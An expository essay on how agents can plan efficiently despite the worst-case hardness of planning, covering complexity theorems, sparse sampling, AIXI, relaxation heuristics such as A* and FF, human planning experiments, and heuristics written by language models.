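# How a generally intelligent system could make good plans quickly without searching every option

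## What planning is, and why checking every plan is infeasible

Planning is choosing a course of action before carrying it out. An agent (a person, robot or program) uses what it knows about its situation to work out a sequence of actions that should lead to its goal. Planning was one of the first subjects in artificial intelligence. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs and the first that could plan. Checking every plan is infeasible because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each further step, and after a few dozen steps there are more than any computer could go through. Yet people plan dinners and journeys all the time, often in seconds.

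Suppose someone at home at six o'clock wants pasta on the table by seven. The *state* is everything in the situation that affects the outcome, such as whether there is pasta in the cupboard, whether the pot is clean, and whether the shop is still open. An *action* changes the state, and most actions have preconditions. For example, the pasta must be in the water before anyone can drain it. The *goal* is a condition that many different states would meet (the pasta may be on the blue plate or the white one). A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a partial outline of one, meant to achieve the goal, and a *planner* is any process that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan.

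The cook also has to know that water on a lit stove will boil. A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It makes *look-ahead* possible, which means working out what would follow from an action without taking it. A *heuristic* is a quick estimate or rule for deciding which options to search first. A crude example is counting the ingredients still missing. Someone who has made the dish five hundred times may skip all of this and go straight from what they see to the next movement. A *policy* is a rule of this kind, which maps a situation (and a goal, where there is one) directly to an action or to probabilities over actions.

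Classical planning is the simplest formal version of planning. *Computational Models of Planning* (Geffner, 2013) defines it by a finite set of states, a known initial state, a set of goal states, the actions applicable in each state, a function f(a, s) that gives the one state resulting from action a in state s, and a cost for each action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state, with each action applicable in the state where it is taken. A plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower total cost, while *satisficing planning* accepts any plan that works. Classical planning leaves out chance and hidden facts, which real tasks such as cooking involve. It is a good place to start because checking every plan is infeasible even in this simplified setting.

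### Counting sequences and counting states

*Exhaustive search* checks every possible sequence of actions up to some length. Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, a *branching factor* of 10. There are 10²⁰ full-length sequences, and a computer that checks a billion of them every second needs 10¹¹ seconds, about 3,200 years. A computer a million times faster would finish in a little over a day, but adding six steps to the plan would bring the time back to about 3,200 years. Cooking dinner, if planned as individual hand movements, involves far more steps than this example and far more possible actions at each step.

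Much of this work is repetition, because different sequences can lead to the same state. Salting the water and then setting the table has the same result as doing them in the other order. A planner that detects this can keep one sequence and drop the other, along with everything that would have followed it. In the example of 10²⁰ sequences, if the final state depended only on how many times the agent took each action, there would be just 10,015,005 different final states, which the same computer could check in a hundredth of a second. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, uses this idea. It treats states as points and actions as arrows between them, and it processes the states one at a time in order of their distance from the start, so that it never has to process the same state twice.

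Its running time grows polynomially with the number of states, meaning no faster than some fixed power of that number. But a situation described by *n* yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible states, because each further fact doubles the count. With 30 facts there are just over a billion states. With 100 there are more than 10³⁰, and by Geffner's figures a computer that generates ten million states a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to get through them, some 300,000 times the age of the universe. Some combinations cannot occur, since a pot that is on the stove is not in the cupboard. In a toy problem of Geffner's, with three places and three tasks, only 24 of the 64 combinations are possible. Excluding impossible combinations typically makes the exponent smaller, but the growth is still exponential. Merging sequences that end in the same state may also save little, because with 67 or more facts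 there are more than 10²⁰ states, enough for every sequence in the running example to end in a different one.

### Bylander's theorem

A cleverer algorithm might still find plans without searching through the states. Ruling that out requires reasoning about all possible algorithms, as complexity theory does. Its central result about planning is thirty years old.

STRIPS is a language for describing planning problems, developed in the late 1960s and named after the Stanford Research Institute. A STRIPS problem lists some yes-or-no facts, says which are true at the start and which must hold at the end, and gives for each action the facts it requires and the facts it makes true or false. These descriptions are compact. For example, the puzzle of restacking *b* toy blocks on a table, one block at a time, takes b² + b facts and b³ − b² actions, so ten blocks need 110 facts and 900 actions. But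 ten blocks can form more than 3.6 million different single towers, and they can also be arranged into several smaller towers.

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. A question in PSPACE is complete for the class if every other question in the class can be translated quickly into it. Deciding whether a plan exists is complete in this sense, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in PSPACE, including all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Planning and Optimization*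 (Helmert and Röger, 2025) states that classical planning therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PSPACE, which would mean that every problem solvable in polynomial memory is also solvable in polynomial time, and hardly any complexity theorist expects that to be true.

The first half of the proof shows that modest memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, since the agent could cut out the loop, so with *n* facts it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Such a plan may still be far too long to write down, so the computer looks for a midpoint instead. To find out whether the agent can get from state A to state B in N steps, it tries every state C in turn and checks whether the agent can get from A to C in half of N steps and from C to B in the other half. It settles each of those questions the same way, until the distance is a single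 action. Since N halves each time, the questions nest only about *n* deep, and the computer has to remember only a few states at each level. For a hundred facts, that takes some tens of thousands of bits, or a few kilobytes. The method is hopelessly slow, but PSPACE limits only memory.

The second half shows that planning is as hard as anything in the class, by building a computer out of actions. The computer is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model: a tape of cells that each hold a symbol, a head that stands at one cell, an internal state, and a table of rules such as "in internal state q, on reading x, write y, move right and go into internal state r". Bylander turns the machine's whole condition into yes-or-no facts. One kind of fact records that cell *i* holds symbol x, another that the head is at cell *i* in internal state q. Three actions then carry out one rule:

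1. If the head is at cell *i* in internal state q and the cell holds x, make a temporary fact true, "carry out the rule for q and x at cell *i*", and delete the fact about the head.
2. If the temporary fact is true and the cell holds x, replace x by y.
3. If the temporary fact is true and the cell holds y, place the head at cell *i* + 1 in internal state r and delete the temporary fact.

Each action has two preconditions and two effects. A last group of actions adds the goal fact, "accept", when the machine stops in an accepting state. The number of facts and actions grows only polynomially with the length of the tape. Because each action depends on the previous action's effects, the agent can only run the machine, and a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. A program that could always tell quickly whether a plan exists could therefore predict the outcome of any computation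 that fits on the tape, without running it.

If the machine is deterministic, the agent in this construction never has more than one useful action to take. The difficulty comes entirely from the length of the plan, whereas in the running example it comes from branching. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) emphasize this distinction in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*. Some problems are hard because their plans are exponentially long and others because their individual actions are hard, but both kinds are classified as PSPACE-complete.

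Later work has tightened the theorem. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recount in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that actions with two preconditions and one effect are already enough for PSPACE-completeness. The exact complexity with one precondition and one effect was still unknown when they wrote. For that smallest case, they ran a two-week computation, which showed that with six facts the longest shortest plan has 39 actions, compared with the 63 that the number of states would allow. Bylander did find restrictions that make planning easy, such as allowing no preconditions, but they exclude nearly all problems of interest. His results also hold for every style of planner, whether it works hierarchically, reacts step by step or reuses old cases. Any method that is fast on some problems must therefore fail or be slow on others.

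### Chance and hidden information

In classical planning, an action has one known result. When results depend on chance, the usual model is the Markov decision process, which specifies the probability of each possible next state and the reward for each action in each state. Since the agent cannot know beforehand which states it will reach, the solution is a policy, which specifies an action for every state, rather than a fixed sequence of actions.

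*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that an agent's best policy can be computed in polynomial time if the agent can always see the state, even when chance affects the outcomes of its actions. When the agent gets only partial signals about the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Such an agent needs a response to every history of signals it might receive, and with ten possible signals at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ histories. Most likely no agent can act optimally in this setting with modest time and memory at each step, even after unlimited computation beforehand. The problem is somewhat easier, NP-complete, for an agent that sees nothing at all, because it needs only one sequence of actions.

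The polynomial-time result for the fully visible case assumes that the states are listed one by one. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* points out that these problems can also be described compactly with state variables, and an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is then exponential in the number of variables. Helmert and Röger give results for compact problems in which an action may have any of several outcomes. With full visibility, deciding whether a plan exists is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. With partial visibility, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

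Some planning problems can't be solved by any algorithm, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, meaning that no program answers correctly in every case. Their journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), states that the agent must have no fixed time limit and only probabilistic information about the state. Roughly, both conditions matter because together they leave no plan length at which the search can safely stop. In classical planning, the search can stop after 2ⁿ steps because some state must have repeated by then. An agent that is unsure of the state has to plan from its probabilities, which can take infinitely many values and so may never repeat.

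The 2003 version extends this result to approximate answers only for problems in which late rewards count as much as early ones, whereas the 1999 abstract extends it to approximation in general. With discounting, where a reward loses value the longer the agent waits for it, the distant future contributes almost nothing. A long enough finite look-ahead then gets as close to the best value as one likes, though it may take far too long.

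### What sampling futures saves

When there are too many possible futures to check, a planner can check a few at random. In an opinion poll, the sample size needed depends on the accuracy wanted and hardly at all on the size of the country's population. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) showed in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that something similar holds for planning when outcomes depend on chance.

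Their algorithm needs a simulator, a world model that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and one randomly drawn next state. It tries each of the *k* actions C times in the simulator from the current state, then does the same from each sampled state, down to a depth of H steps, the horizon. It assigns zero worth to the states at the bottom of the resulting tree. Working back up, it estimates the worth of each action as its immediate reward plus the discounted average worth of its C sampled next states, and the worth of each state as that of its best action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate at the root, observes the actual next state, and repeats the search from there.

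The amount of computation for one decision is on the order of (kC)ᴴ, which doesn't depend on the number of states, so there could be infinitely many. The planner only needs to estimate the average value of the states an action leads to. A small sample is good enough for that, even though it gives a poor picture of where the action may lead. Most of the proof shows that the errors in these estimates stay under control as they pass up the tree.

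However, the number of simulator calls still grows exponentially with the horizon. In a problem with ten actions, rewards of at most 1 per step, and a discount of 0.9 per step, no policy can collect more than 10 in total. Guaranteeing a result within 1 of the best possible would require, by the published formulas, a depth of 79 and about 59 billion samples of each action at every point of the tree, which comes to more than 10⁹⁰⁰ simulator calls for one decision. Nobody would run the algorithm at those settings. It can be useful with smaller ones, but without the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce the computation. For instance, sampling less at greater depth reduces the number of calls to about its square root. Where a rough estimate of state values is available, the planner can also use it at the bottom of the tree instead of zeros.

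They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better without further assumptions. The running example, with ten actions at each of 20 steps and one rewarded sequence among 10²⁰, is like a lock with a 20-digit combination that gives no sign until the last digit is entered. Each action has a certain result, and a planner using a simulator of the lock learns only whether a complete combination works, so any method has to try a good part of the combinations. Their proof uses the same construction with two actions per step, for which the number of simulator calls needed grows like 2ᴴ. Sampling helps when each action may lead to very many places, but it is no better than exhaustive search when there is a long chain of choices with no hint along the way.

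### AIXI, an ideal agent that cannot run

So far the agent has had a correct model of its world, or at least a simulator. We can drop that assumption too and ask what the best possible agent would do if it knew nothing in advance and had unlimited computation. Marcus Hutter's answer was an agent called AIXI, which he described in a 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and more fully three years later.

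In the account that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives, agent and environment take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are programs, all the programs there are, each of which turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2 to the power of −ℓ, so that a hypothesis 10 bits longer counts about a thousand times less. This is Occam's razor in numbers. AIXI discards every program that would not have produced exactly what it has observed so far, and uses the rest to weigh its possible futures. In cycle *k*, with *m* as the last cycle it cares about, it chooses

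aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ

Each "max" runs over the actions available to the agent in one cycle, and each "Σ" runs over the observations and rewards it might receive in response. The bracket is the total reward along one future, and ξ is the combined weight of all the programs that fit both the past and that future. "Arg max" picks the first action of the best branch. The formula describes an exhaustive search over every future under every computable hypothesis.

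Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI, but even AIXI cannot do well in every environment. In his example, the first action determines whether the agent is rewarded forever or never, and nothing indicates which action leads to which outcome. Whichever action an agent chooses, there is a possible world in which it is an irreversible mistake, and unlimited computing power cannot remove that risk.

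AIXI is also incomputable. Computing ξ requires adding up contributions from infinitely many programs. Some of these run forever without producing the next output, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. A computer can approximate ξ more and more closely, but it can't calculate how large the remaining error is.

Hutter therefore constructed AIXItl, a version that can run in principle and is measured only against programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. Before acting, it checks every string of symbols up to some length *p* and keeps those that are valid proofs that a particular program never overestimates its expected reward. In each cycle, it runs every program that has such a proof and is short enough, and each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. The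 proofs prevent it from choosing an action because a program overestimated the reward.

Each cycle takes about 2ˡ · t steps. For programs of 1,000 bits, the size of a 125-character text message, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. The search for proofs, which runs only once, adds about p² · 2ᵖ steps. This is by far the larger number, since a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Hutter acknowledges all this, as well as a subtler weakness. AIXItl is only sure to match programs whose good results could be proved in advance, and a program might act well without any such proof. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes AIXI as a model for theoretical discussion of the limitations of AI, which seems about right.

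Hutter defends the theory by arguing that it reduces artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions". That helps explain what a perfect planner would compute, but not how a planner can be quick, because explaining that requires answering those computational questions. Hutter concedes this, and expects a usable system to need special-purpose methods from the start.

### What the worst case leaves open

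Some writers take the hardness of planning as evidence that neither people nor machines can have a general ability to plan, and that the mind must be a collection of specialised modules that evolved for particular problems. Geffner has two replies. First, if there are many modules, something unspecialised has to decide which of them to use and when. Second, and more importantly, the theorems show only that no planner efficiently solves every problem from every domain. They don't rule out a planner that solves an endless supply of problems, including many from domains its designers never saw, and planning competitions test programs on such domains.

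The blocks puzzle shows how much room there is between the two. Finding the shortest way to restack a set of blocks is NP-hard. Finding some way is trivial: put every block on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up, at a cost of no more than two moves per block. The number of arrangements plays no part, because the puzzle has a structure that makes looking through them unnecessary, and because the planner has stopped insisting on the best plan. (Giving up the best plan does not always help. For STRIPS problems in general, finding any plan and finding a shortest one are both PSPACE-complete.)

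Some evidence suggests that the problems an agent actually meets are like this, but it is not decisive. According to Bäckström and Jonsson, most of the standard test problems in planning are NP-complete or easier, many planners handle them well, and many applications never need the exponentially long plans that help to put STRIPS in PSPACE. But NP-complete problems can still be hard, and researchers chose the test problems, so they may not represent the problems an agent would meet in the world. Bylander concluded from his own theorem that a theory requiring intractable computations cannot explain intelligence, because no intelligent creature has time for them. He also argued that a language too weak to express hard problems would not be general. He thought it worth studying average difficulty and the structure of whole problems instead, such as goals that an agent can achieve one after another.

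Researchers disagree about where that structure lies and how an agent should find it. Some derive heuristics from the problem's description by solving a relaxation, an easier version with some constraints dropped. Others break the problem into subgoals and use a measure called width for how many facts a planner must track at once to reach each one. A third group guides the search with estimates learned from earlier problems, and a fourth thinks that enough training can make search unnecessary and leave only a policy. Still others disagree with all four groups and argue that an agent should plan only a short way ahead, act early, and plan again once it has seen what happened. Researchers across these groups also disagree about whether trained networks that seem to act without search are searching internally, whether every general planner must contain a world model, and whether planning skill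 carries over to problems unlike those an agent has learned from. An agent must also carry out its plans, through messages to people and machines or through a body, and people disagree about whether a planner needs a body.

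## The view that heuristics can be derived from the problem itself

A driver looking for a route can save effort by first trying the roads that head towards the destination, but that rule doesn't help with cooking dinner or calming an argument. Most useful heuristics are similarly specialised, which makes general planning puzzling. Someone who has never organised a conference can usually manage it, even though nobody gave them heuristics for conferences. Either people already have a huge stock of heuristics for problems they have not yet met, or they can make new ones when they need them.

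Much of the research on planning is about deriving heuristics from the problem itself. The best-understood method is *relaxation*, which means dropping some of the problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using that solution, or just its cost, as a guide to the original problem.

### Relaxation and A*

Suppose a van has to take the shortest route from a depot to a customer, and it must stay on the roads. Without that constraint, the shortest route is a straight line, which is easy to measure on a map. The van can't drive in a straight line, but the straight-line distance from any place to the customer is a quick estimate of how far the van would have to drive from there. The planner then restores the constraint and searches the real roads, using these estimates to decide where to look first.

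The standard method for such a search is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For every place *n* that the search has reached, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is the estimate for the rest of the way. A* repeatedly picks the place with the lowest f and follows the roads out of it. It stops when the place it picks is the destination.

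Say that roads lead from the depot to a mill, a chapel and a quarry, with these distances in kilometres:

| Place | g (road from the depot) | h (straight line to the customer) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Chapel | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Quarry | 4 | 12 | 16 |

A* examines the mill first. The road from there to the customer winds round a lake for 8 km, so this route is 14 km long. The chapel has an f of only 11, so there may be a shorter route through it, and A* examines it next. From the chapel it is 6 km to the customer, which makes that route 12 km long. The customer now has the lowest f, so the search ends. A* never examines the roads out of the quarry, because any route through it is at least 16 km long. Dijkstra's algorithm, which uses only g, would have started with the quarry because it is closest to the depot. A planner that used only h would have gone through the mill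 and returned the 14 km route.

Ignoring the quarry is safe only if the estimate is never too high. The minimum cost of a relaxed problem meets this condition. Every plan that solves the real problem still works when a constraint is dropped, so the relaxed problem's minimum cost can't exceed the real one's. Planning researchers call an estimate that is never too high *admissible*. With such an estimate, A* always returns a lowest-cost plan, because when it stops, every unfinished alternative has an f at least as high as the cost of the plan it has found.

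How much to drop is a matter of judgement. Dropping everything makes h zero everywhere, which turns A* into Dijkstra's algorithm, while dropping nothing makes h exact but means it takes as long to compute as the original answer. A good relaxation removes whatever makes the problem slow to solve while changing the answer as little as possible.

### Ignoring that actions undo facts

A classical planner has only the formal description of a problem, so it needs a constraint that it can drop from any such description. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011; first published in 2001) describes a planner named Fast-Forward, or FF. Each STRIPS action has a list of facts that it makes false. FF's relaxed problem leaves out these lists, so once a fact is true, it stays true. In the relaxed problem, a van that drives from the depot to a street is in both places, and a shopper who pays still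 has the money.

Suppose the van is at the depot with three parcels for neighbours in one street, and has to come back afterwards. The real plan takes five actions: drive there, hand over three parcels, drive back. The relaxed plan takes four, because the van still counts as being at the depot after it drives away, so it doesn't need to drive back. To find the relaxed plan, FF starts with the facts that are true now, adds everything that the possible actions would make true, and repeats this until all the goals have appeared. Then it works backwards, choosing an action for each goal and further actions for the preconditions of those. It never has to revise a choice, because no action can undo the effects of another, so the computation takes only polynomial time. The estimate h is the number of actions chosen.

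An earlier planner, HSP, used the same relaxation but added up the cost of each goal separately. It would count the drive once for every parcel and estimate six actions, one too many, whereas FF's estimate of four is one too few. With ten parcels, the real plan takes 12 actions, while HSP would estimate 20 and FF 11. FF's estimates can also be too high, so they are not admissible either. The shortest relaxed plan would give an admissible estimate, but finding it is NP-hard, so FF uses whatever relaxed plan it builds.

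FF then searches outwards from the current state until it meets a state with a lower estimate, commits to the actions that lead there, and starts again from that point. The relaxed plan also suggests which actions are worth trying. On one large scheduling problem, FF looked at 637 states with 523,030 successors between them, and only 7,663 of these came from actions that it considered helpful. At the international planning competition in 2000, FF outperformed all the other fully automatic planners. It solved one problem with 50 blocks in 1.27 seconds, where a rival called System-R took 892. (System-R solved every blocks problem in that set, however, and FF only about two thirds.)

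Because FF never takes back a commitment, it can get stuck in a dead end, a state from which no plan reaches the goal. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011), which extends the method to numbers, points out that the estimate can look normal in such a state. If FF gets stuck, it starts again with *greedy best-first search*, which always continues from the state with the lowest h but keeps the alternatives in memory. FF also had trouble with two delivery domains in which fuel was limited, where an older planner solved seven problems that FF could not. FF's estimate comes from a simplified problem where nothing becomes false, so fuel never runs out.

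The relaxation therefore works well when undoing matters little and badly when it is central to the problem. Hoffmann and Nebel developed FF by testing it on the field's usual benchmarks, which they acknowledge biased the design. They also suspected that most of those benchmarks had a simple structure that made them easy for a greedy planner. The competition results are therefore weaker evidence about performance on unfamiliar problems than they might seem.

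Relaxation also needs a description of the problem to relax, and an agent in the world rarely has a complete one. In *Scaling up ML-based Black-box Planning with Partial STRIPS Models*, Greco, Torralba and colleagues (2022) tested whether a partial description could be enough. In one domain, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver parcels, their partial description covered only the flights between cities. They computed FF's estimate from such fragments and combined it with a neural network's learned estimate. The combination could reduce the search considerably where the learned estimate did poorly by itself, and sometimes a small fragment was enough. However, the tests used textbook domains, and people who knew the full description chose the fragments.

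### Hard constraints first, easy ones later

FF drops the same constraint from every problem. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that people choose which constraints to drop, and that this is a large part of how they plan. He uses "general-purpose search" to mean a planner that can handle a wide range of problems and goals. Such a planner doesn't have to propose whole plans and discard the bad ones. Wentworth thinks many people assume it does, and conclude that no efficient mind would work that way because it would be so wasteful. Even A* searches for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding routes to places in between and extending the promising ones, rather than by generating complete routes and comparing them.

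Wentworth's essay *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* begins with a trip to his parents for the holidays. He books the plane tickets before planning how to reach the airport, because there are several ways to get there and any of them will do. He calls easily satisfied constraints like getting to the airport *slack*, and constraints that are hard to satisfy, such as finding an affordable seat just before Christmas, *taut*. He solves the problem for the taut constraints alone, then keeps that solution fixed and fits the slack ones around it. This saves a lot of work because each constraint involves only a few of the trip's many choices. For example, booking the flight involves the date, time and price, but not what to pack.

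A* uses only the cost of the relaxed solution, as a lower bound, and discards the straight line itself, whereas Wentworth's traveller keeps the relaxed solution and builds the real plan on it. This is much faster but gives no guarantee, and if the traveller was wrong about which constraints are slack, much of the plan has to be discarded. For example, someone who assumes the flight is the easy part and goes to the airport on 22 December to buy a ticket will probably not get a seat before Christmas. Wentworth therefore advises starting with the hardest part. If the holiday budget is $1,000 and flights cost $800, a hotel booked before checking flights will probably cost more than the $200 left.

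One objection is that the traveller must still find a flight, perhaps by proposing flights and rejecting the ones that don't work. Wentworth accepts this. Trial and error is fine for a problem with three or four variables, and he thinks most of the useful work is reducing a big problem to small ones like that.

Wentworth argues that heuristics can be general because they depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For a person who is always short of time, "find a free slot first" is a good start to planning a meeting, a workout or an evening at the cinema. Straight-line distance helps in planning a drive between almost any two cities. Constraints such as the laws of physics, a person's income and the length of the day stay the same whatever the person is trying to do, so a planner that has learned which constraints usually limit its options can use that knowledge for new goals.

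In an unfamiliar environment, a planner has to find out which constraints are taut (hard to satisfy) and which are slack (easy to satisfy). Wentworth's example is someone who knows nothing about spaceflight trying to put an object into orbit without a big rocket. They might think of lifting it with a weather balloon, firing it from an enormous gun, throwing it off a tower that reaches into space, or whirling it round on a long tether and letting go. With the balloon or the tower, the object would fall back down, because staying in orbit requires moving sideways at several kilometres per second. The planner learns from these two failures that height is slack and sideways speed is taut. It can then ignore height and look for ways of reaching the speed, see how those fail, and so on. This is the exception to starting with the hardest part, because a planner that can't yet tell hard from easy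 may learn most by trying something that looks easy.

### Whether people drop details when they plan

Wentworth supports his account with everyday examples, but people are not always good observers of their own thinking. Ho, Abel and colleagues tested part of his account experimentally in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021, published in *Nature* in 2022). They examined whether people leave out the parts of a problem that don't affect their plan.

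In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Every maze had seven obstacles, all visible from the start. Ho and colleagues compared the participants with a model that plans as if only some of the obstacles existed and then tries the plan in the real maze. It scores each choice of obstacles by

value = U(plan) − number of obstacles considered

where U falls by one for every step the plan takes in the real maze, including steps wasted on walking into an obstacle that the plan ignored. An obstacle is worth considering only if ignoring it would cost more than keeping it in mind.

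After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and the ratings followed the model's predictions. To test whether people simply remembered the obstacles they passed, Ho and colleagues built mazes with obstacles that mattered for the choice of route but lay far from the best path. They then showed participants two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both how often people were right and how confident they were, even after accounting for the memories of two other groups, one that had looked at the same mazes without planning and one that had followed a trail of breadcrumbs along somebody else's path. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones that were relevant according to the model. Ho and colleagues also tested ten other explanations, such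 as distance from the path and the side effects of ordinary heuristic search. On each of their nine measures, removing their own model from the statistical analysis worsened the fit the most or second most of all the factors.

This is good evidence that people plan with a reduced version of the problem, at least in small mazes where they can see everything. It doesn't explain how they find the right reduction. The model tries all 128 combinations of seven obstacles and plans with each of them, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues offer the model as a standard for comparison with people, and leave open how people approximate it.

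*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which a person starts a simulation with hardly any objects in it, looks where it is heading, and adds an object only when it turns out to be in the way. The model includes a small share of the objects and still makes useful predictions. If people do something similar, they don't need to know in advance which constraints to leave out, because they can restore each one when it begins to matter.

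### Writing a program for the problem

Another way to get a heuristic is to study the problem and write a program for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, illustrated this with the Rubik's cube. The cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions, and any of them can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. Computer scientists needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming, and a cluster of computers, to find solutions that short, which no one finds by thinking about the cube in the ordinary way. They succeeded by understanding the cube's structure and building a different kind of planner to exploit it. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine must be able to do original computer science and write its own code if it is to find better plans than humanity has found. The argument applies only to planners that ambitious, since Google Maps finds good routes without doing original computer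 science.

By 2025 language models could do a modest version of this. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave a model the formal description of a domain (a family of problems with the same kinds of action), two sample problems, and heuristics for two other domains, then asked it to write a heuristic as Python code. They repeated the request 25 times per domain, tried all the results on training problems, and kept the one that solved the most. They then used it in an ordinary greedy best-first search on new problems. The search applies only legal actions and checks the goal itself, so a bad heuristic can waste time but can't produce an invalid plan.

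There were 90 test problems in each of eight domains, many of them much larger than the training problems. The largest blocks problem in training had 29 blocks, and the largest in the test had 488. These are the numbers solved:

| Heuristic | Planner written in | Solved, of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Python | 120 |
| FF | Python | 243 |
| FF | C++ (much faster) | 295 |
| Best of six standard hand-made heuristics | C++ | 324 |
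| Best existing learned heuristic | C++ | 371 |
| Written by the language model DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

All the experiments together cost about $7 in model fees, but the results were uneven. In Floortile, where robots paint a floor, DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 4 problems, while FF solved 10 in the same Python planner. In Spanner it solved 70, while FF and the other hand-made heuristics each solved 30. A worker in Spanner walks down a one-way corridor, picking up the spanners needed at the far end. Under FF's relaxation, the worker still counts as being at the start of the corridor after leaving it and can always fetch another spanner, so walking past one looks harmless. DeepSeek R1's heuristic accounts for the one-way constraint, which FF drops, by assigning a spanner to each loose nut and adding a large penalty if there are not enough.

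Some of these domains have been in textbooks for decades, so the language model probably succeeded partly because people had already written about them. Later work shows signs of this too. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, had language models repeatedly rewrite heuristics that must work in any domain, and kept the best versions. On eight domains not used in this process, their best heuristic solved 368 of 720 problems, compared with 352 for the strongest of 19 hand-made ones. It had evolved from a heuristic that gives no guidance, yet it turned out to be a variant of FF, which the models had evidently learned in training. Its main novelty is a penalty for relaxed plans in which several actions change the same variable. Such actions may well undo each other's effects, which the relaxation ignores, and the penalty roughly corrects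 for this.

A program can also choose the relaxation. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), Phung, Drexler and colleagues had a language model write programs that select a few facts to keep from each problem and drop the rest. Whatever the program selects, the estimate from the reduced problem is never too high, so A* still returns an optimal plan. The programs equalled or beat the best standard selection method in at least four of seven domains. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) takes a similar approach to problems that are awkward to express in the usual planning language, with both the problem and the heuristic written as ordinary code.

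### The cost of an almost perfect heuristic

Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, showed that A* can still require a great deal of search with an almost perfect heuristic. They considered a heuristic more accurate than anyone could hope to have. If h*(s) is the fewest actions needed to reach the goal from state s, their heuristic returns h*(s) − c for some small constant c, or zero where that would be negative. With c = 1, it is never wrong by more than one action.

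They applied it to Gripper, a domain in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. A* has to examine at least 125 states with 4 balls and at least 5,046,269 with 16, which is half of all states. Once the heuristic's error reaches 3, A* examines practically every state and does no better than a search without a heuristic.

The reason is that A* must examine every state whose f = g + h is lower than a plan's cost before it can prove that plan optimal. A lower-cost plan might pass through any of those states. For a state on an optimal plan, g plus the true remaining cost equals the optimal cost, so if h is one too low, f is also one too low and A* must examine that state. The amount of extra work depends on how many states lie on optimal plans. In Gripper, the robot can carry the balls in any order, so half of all states lie on some optimal plan when the number of balls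 is even, and nearly all of them do when it is odd.

Helmert and Röger proved results similar to the one for Gripper for an elevator domain and for the blocks puzzle, and state that such results hold for most of the standard domains in which good plans are easy to find. Older, more encouraging theorems assumed that no two routes lead to the same state, which is false in all the common test domains. Heuristics this accurate are also mostly unavailable in practice, because for the standard domains where finding a best plan is NP-hard, a fast heuristic with a constant error would imply P = NP.

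One solution is to keep the same heuristic and use symmetries in the problem to shrink the search. The balls in Gripper are interchangeable, and a planner that treats them that way only has to track how many are in each place. With 16 balls, this reduces the number of situations from ten million to 128. Helmert and Röger recommend work on such symmetries, though they found few general methods for exploiting them.

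### Accepting a good plan

The other solution is to stop requiring the best plan. Two of the leading optimal planners of the time could solve no more than 8 of the 20 standard Gripper problems, and a search with no heuristic solved the same 8 quickly. FF solved all 20 in milliseconds. Hoffmann and Nebel report that its Gripper plans are optimal and that the number of states it evaluates grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. An agent can move the balls to the other room without proving that no shorter plan exists, and Helmert and Röger say this proof is the main difficulty, rather than finding the optimal plan.

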